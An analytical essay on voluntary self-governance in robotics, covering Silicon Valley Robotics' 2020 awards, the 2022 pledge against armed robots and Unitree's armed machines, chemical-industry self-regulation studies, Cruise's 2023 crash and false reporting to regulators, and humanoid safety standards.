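Silicon Valley Robotics (SVR) invited entries for its awards in July 2020. Its call for entries, *Enter the SVR Industry Awards 2020!* (2020), listed five categories: Innovation, Commercialization, Design, Advocacy and Overall Excellence. SVR's advisory board set the standard for each. By the time SVR announced the results on 14 December, it had renamed the awards the Good Robot awards and changed some of the categories. Robohub's *Celebrating the good robots!* (2020) counted 52 recipients. SVR's announcement gives the total as 50, but lists the same 52 names, with a few in different categories.

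| Category | Stated test | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall Excellence | Judges' discretion | 2 | Fetch Robotics, Ambidextrous |
| Innovation | Released since the start of 2019 and having an impact in robotics | 10 | Hello Robot's Stretch, Halodi's Eve |
| Visionary | Leadership in applying robotics, at venture-backed or acquired companies with undisclosed revenue | 11 | Cruise, Zipline, Zoox |
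| Commercialization | $1 million in revenue | 9 | Catalia Health, Matternet |
| Entrepreneurship | None given | 1 | Yateou |
| Community Champion | Contribution to the robotics community | 19 | Willow Garage, Ayanna Howard |

None of these is a test of responsible design. In 2023 Keay wrote on Robohub that the awards "consider the responsible design as well as technological innovation and commercial success". The judges may have considered responsible design in private, but SVR published no criterion for it and didn't explain how they assessed it. The Design award, the category closest to Keay's argument, was in the call but not in the results, and SVR gave no reason. Even that award would have covered ease of manufacture, industrial design and how people interact with the robot, with no mention of safety or privacy.

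The Visionary test is nearly the same as the one SVR had first announced for Commercialization, applied to companies that keep their revenue private. Accordingly, Robohub's *Who are the Visionary companies in robotics?* (2020) gave the funding raised by most of the winners, such as $67 million for Covariant and over $233 million for Zipline. It also mentioned some social benefits: Zipline's drones deliver medical supplies, and Built Robotics, which automates earthmoving machines, had partnered with a labour union to train operators. It praised Cruise, the self-driving car company that lost its California driverless permits in 2023, for testing on San Francisco's difficult streets and for delivering groceries and meals to vulnerable residents during the pandemic. Cruise had begun testing cars without drivers only ten days before the awards, and the citation gave no crash or safety figures.

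Ethics was most visible among the Community Champions, who included Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Rumman Chowdhury, all known for exposing harms from AI systems. Honouring them showed founders which people SVR admired, but it didn't require any company to act on their findings.

Several winners also had close ties to SVR. Silicon Valley Robotics' *Information about SVR Membership for 2023* names six of the association's founding organisations, and three of them received awards: Willow Garage, SRI International and a NASA robotics group. So did Robohub, which Keay co-founded. Some of these choices are easy to defend. Willow Garage, for example, created ROS, the open-source software on which much of the industry relies. But an award for good conduct has little value unless outsiders trust the judges, and to earn that trust SVR would need a panel with fewer connections to the winners.

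Keay is right that awards can begin sooner than standards or certification. SVR went from its call for entries to 52 recipients in five months, partly because its criteria were easy to check. A judge can look up a release date or ask for a revenue figure without deciding what responsible design means. Standards committees are slow largely because they have to settle such questions, and the judges of an award that measured responsibility would have to settle some of them too.

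SVR wouldn't have to settle them all. It could start with what a judge can check in an afternoon, such as whether the robot carries a visible identifier, whether its maker has published a model card, and whether bystanders can tell when a remote operator is watching. It would also have to give the award regularly, because a company won't change a design to win a prize that may never be offered again. In September 2025, the awards page of Silicon Valley Robotics (2020) still showed the 2020 call for entries, which suggests there was no second round.

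Halodi shows how early SVR could have asked such questions. The company was shortlisted in the Robot Launch competition in 2016 and won an Innovation award in 2020 for its humanoid, Eve. It later renamed itself 1X and took orders for NEO, the home robot that a remote employee can control and see through. SVR therefore dealt with the company nine and five years before NEO went on sale. Neither the competition's published criteria nor the award's covered what a visitor to the house would know about the person watching.

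## Whether voluntary norms hold without enforcement

Critics of self-governance would expect SVR's norms to be less effective because it has no sanctions. A company can sign up to a norm to improve its reputation without changing what it does, while a competitor that never signed can sell products the others have agreed not to sell. SVR would find it hard to object, because it needs the goodwill of the companies it would have to discipline. Critics make these objections to self-governance in general and don't seem to have directed them at Keay by name. The objections apply to her proposals to the extent that those rely on goodwill, so they are strong against awards but weak against a registry that every operator has to join.

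### The pledge against armed robots

In October 2022 six robot makers made a pledge close to Keay's first rule. In an open letter, printed in full in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree said they would not weaponize their general-purpose mobile robots or software, or support anyone else who did. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk of weaponization. They said they did not object to "existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws.

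The signatories admitted that their promise was not enough and asked policymakers to prohibit misuse. But they appointed nobody to hear complaints and set no penalty for breaking the pledge. Vice's *Robot Dog Maker Boston Dynamics Pledges Not to Let Its Robots Kill* criticised the exception for governments and asked how the companies would control their buyers and what would bind manufacturers that hadn't signed. Boston Dynamics replied that its terms of sale forbid customers to use its robots as weapons or fit weapons to them. A contract improves on an open letter because it gives the company grounds to act against a customer, but the company still has to discover the breach and be willing to act.

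Most of the documented problems since then concern Unitree, a Chinese company that dominates the market for robot dogs. It had trouble tracking its products even before it signed. In August 2022, after Russian media showed its Go1 model with a rocket launcher, Unitree said it couldn't trace the robot and blamed resellers, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*.

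The policy analyst Charles Sun (2026) writes in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* that in December 2022, two months after the pledge, North University of China recorded a purchase from Unitree as intended for "weapon science and technology". Sun also reports that Chinese state television showed Unitree's B1 robots carrying assault rifles in a 2024 exercise with Cambodian forces, and that a training exercise at a college in Chongqing in July 2025 featured Unitree machines with rifles and rocket launchers. By August 2026 an armed version of a newer model, the AS2-W, had reportedly appeared in joint military drills in Mongolia, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*. Michael Martina of Reuters reported that US Marines also armed a Unitree robot, attaching a rocket launcher to a Go1 in September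 2023.

Unitree said in an August 2025 statement that it has always been a civilian company and that third parties made all the military modifications. Sun thinks this is more or less true. He says tax breaks, university purchasing and seats on standards committees draw successful Chinese companies into military supply without anyone ordering them to. If he is right, Unitree may have kept its promise not to arm robots itself.

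Its promise to review customers looks much weaker, since it applies only "when possible" and Unitree can decide how hard to try. Unitree may never have seen the university's purchase records, but it should have asked questions about a university historically known as the "First School for People's Ordnance". Still, a company that sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, including a model priced at $1,600, can't interview every buyer.

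The US government has since penalised Unitree, though not for breaking the pledge. The Pentagon put the company on its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026). The research firm Kharon noted that the Pentagon had published and quickly withdrawn an earlier version in February. In July the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots, citing cybersecurity and supply chains, according to Ford (2026), in *US bans Chinese and foreign-made humanoid robots*. On its face, that ban also covers ANYbotics, a Swiss signatory, because it applies whether or not a company has kept the pledge.

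There is less evidence about companies that didn't sign the pledge. Martina reports that Ghost Robotics, an American competitor that didn't sign, has shipped about 1,000 robot dogs, mostly to military and government customers. But those customers mainly use them for surveillance and search, which the pledge didn't rule out.

The signatories' call for legislation may prove more useful than the promise itself. An association that can't discipline its own members can still ask for a law that binds them and companies that never joined. When Massachusetts lawmakers introduced a bill on armed robots, Boston Dynamics' head of policy cited the pledge in a statement published by the ACLU of Massachusetts. A later version, *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies*, would ban making, selling or using a robot with a weapon mounted on it, but would exempt the Defense Department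 and its contractors. *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (Wessling, 2025) reported that the director of MassRobotics, a cluster association like SVR, testified in favour. On 20 July 2026 the law firm Mintz (2026) wrote that the current bill, H.5444, had a realistic chance of passing in the last weeks of the session.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The best evidence on whether such programmes change behaviour comes from the chemical industry. American chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care programme at the end of the 1980s, after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Their trade association required every member to commit to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely, but for years it required no outside audit.

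Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that plants had to file with the federal government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. The companies that joined were dirtier to begin with, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

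They couldn't assign companies to the programme at random, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used a different method in 2013 and got a worse result, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a companion study, however, they found that membership substantially reduced accidents. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while slow pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If that carries over to robots, companies will probably follow voluntary norms on preventing falls and fires better than norms on filming visitors.

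Sanctions and outside audits do seem to help. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes in 2003 and found that the one with a credible threat of expulsion, in forestry, attracted cleaner companies. In 2005, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that plants certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that requires independent audits, cut their emissions more than other plants. Studies of the standard don't all agree, and its audits check management procedures rather than measure pollution. Still, the chemical association made independent certification a condition of membership from 2005.

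King and Lenox could detect the problem only because federal law made every plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. Nobody collects comparable figures on humanoids. If SVR persuaded 200 companies to adopt the Five Laws, a researcher would have no common record of injuries or privacy complaints for comparing those companies with the ones that refused.

### Cruise after the crash

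Regulators did have such a reporting rule for driverless cars, and Cruise broke it. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. The department said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting and officials had learned of it from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the full video.

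Cruise's first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration left out that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian, and in September 2024 the company agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million. That November, in a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. Lawyers Cruise had hired to investigate had earlier found no deliberate attempt to deceive regulators. They blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

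Cruise won its Good Robot award almost three years before the crash, and the judges could hardly have predicted what happened. Even a good test of responsible design would have examined the cars, but the worst of the failure was how managers dealt with regulators after the crash. SVR could not have punished Cruise by withdrawing the award either, because the company had far more to lose elsewhere. The fines, together with the $112,500 Cruise paid to California's utilities commission, came to about $2.1 million, which was small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company. Losing the permits did much more damage because it took the cars off the road. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024 and absorbed what was left of the company in 2025.

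### Standards for robots that can fall over

Humanoid safety standards are the best case for involving companies early, because the difficult questions are technical and the people who build the robots know most about them. An emergency stop that cuts the power makes most factory robots safe, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance and will fall. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) puts the average humanoid at 66 kilograms and warns that one could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath. The robot could instead kneel or sit down slowly, but that requires working motors and software, which may be what has failed. The Information reported that work on this problem had exposed a rift among roboticists over how strict the standards should be, and a legislature would face the same disagreement with less information.

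Prather and Keller, writing for an IEEE study group, found that most existing robot standards are written for a machine that is fixed or stands by itself, and they called stability the critical bottleneck. They recommended that ASTM, another standards organisation, lead on test methods, IEEE on measures of performance, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on safety thresholds. Their recommendations were a plan for writing standards and did not set any limits.

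ISO's standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. By June 2026 ISO had sent a draft to its committee for comment, and Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) found in September that the standard had no publication date. The draft covers only workplaces closed to the public, and it excludes robots whose movement an operator controls entirely. It therefore doesn't cover a home robot such as NEO, and wouldn't cover NEO even in a factory while a remote employee was steering it.

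The EU's new machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but DIN, the German standards body, only began its project to adopt ISO 25785-1 in March 2026. Until Europe has a recognised standard, humanoid makers will have to prove safety some other way. Keay usually complains that rules arrive after the technology, but in this case a general law was ready before the industry had agreed on the details.

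Companies also want different things from government depending on whose conduct would be restricted. Agility Robotics signed the 2022 letter asking policymakers to prohibit the misuse of robots. In 2026 its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, asked American policymakers to favour voluntary, industry-led safety standards over binding regulation, according to Le Fil Robotique. There is a reasonable case for this, since a law written now could lock in the wrong way of stopping a humanoid. But a safety law would restrict Agility itself, whereas a ban on armed robots mostly restricts its customers.

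Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, wants binding rules for home robots, including mandatory reporting of injuries and near misses. He also proposes that companies that comply with an established safety framework be liable only for negligence, while those that don't comply be liable for any harm their robots cause. This would give companies a strong reason to follow a voluntary standard, but Ingold admits that no suitable framework is mature yet and that new federal rules are unlikely soon.

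In China, the government sets the timetable for humanoid robot standards. In February 2026 the industry ministry published a national system of standards, drawn up by a committee of more than 120 researchers, executives and policymakers. The plan covers emergency stops, limits on force, and a safe state for a robot to enter when it loses its connection, according to Robotics and Automation News. The ministry's August proposal would add standards on ethics and social-impact assessment, Xinhua reported. In October regulators approved the first six national standards, which take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

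The Chinese system still depends heavily on companies. Unitree helped draft the October standard on how robots perceive their surroundings, and Unitree's founder is a deputy head of the ministry's committee. The standard is only "recommended", so manufacturers can ignore it. Judging by their titles, none of the six standards is mainly about safety. Under government leadership, China has produced national standards quickly but hasn't yet settled how a humanoid should shut down around people.

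### From ethics to standards to law

In *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, Winfield and Jirotka (2018) explain how a voluntary norm can acquire force. In their model, which they admit is simplified, ethical principles lead to standards and standards lead to regulation. For example, people first agree that a care robot must be safe. A committee then turns this principle into requirements that a laboratory can check, and a regulator refuses to license a robot that fails them. Some standards take hold without regulation. Nobody has to use the Wi-Fi standard, but a company that ignored it would have trouble selling its products. Government purchasing contracts can put similar pressure on a whole supply chain.

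The British Standards Institution incorporated the EPSRC principles, which Keay adapted, into BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. It published the guide in April 2016, seven months before SVR published its own version of the principles. The guide tells designers how to assess hazards such as deception, addiction and loss of privacy. But it is only guidance, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty unless a customer or regulator has asked the company to follow it.

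Winfield and Jirotka also set out what a company should do in the meantime, and several of their proposals resemble Keay's.

| Keay's measure | Nearest proposal in Winfield and Jirotka | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot registry | An "ethical black box" that records what a robot sensed and did | A registry identifies the operator, while a recorder helps explain the accident |
| Algorithmic transparency | Testable levels of transparency for users, certifiers and investigators | Investigators would get more than a public model card |
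| Review boards | Companies publish the members and terms of any ethics board | The board belongs to the company |
| Ombudspeople | A confidential channel for employees | Keay's would hear complaints from the public |
| Awards | None | They rely on certification and purchasing conditions |

Keay's list does more for outsiders, such as a pedestrian who has been hit or a visitor who has been filmed. Winfield and Jirotka's proposals do more to establish what went wrong inside the company, and they explain how a principle becomes a requirement, which Keay mostly leaves open. They also call for an independent body to investigate robot accidents, as aviation authorities investigate air crashes, which Keay's five measures don't include. Winfield and Jack Stilgoe had argued in the Guardian that year that self-driving car companies should not be allowed to investigate their own crashes. Five years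 later, California officials and Cruise were arguing over how much of the company's video the officials had seen.
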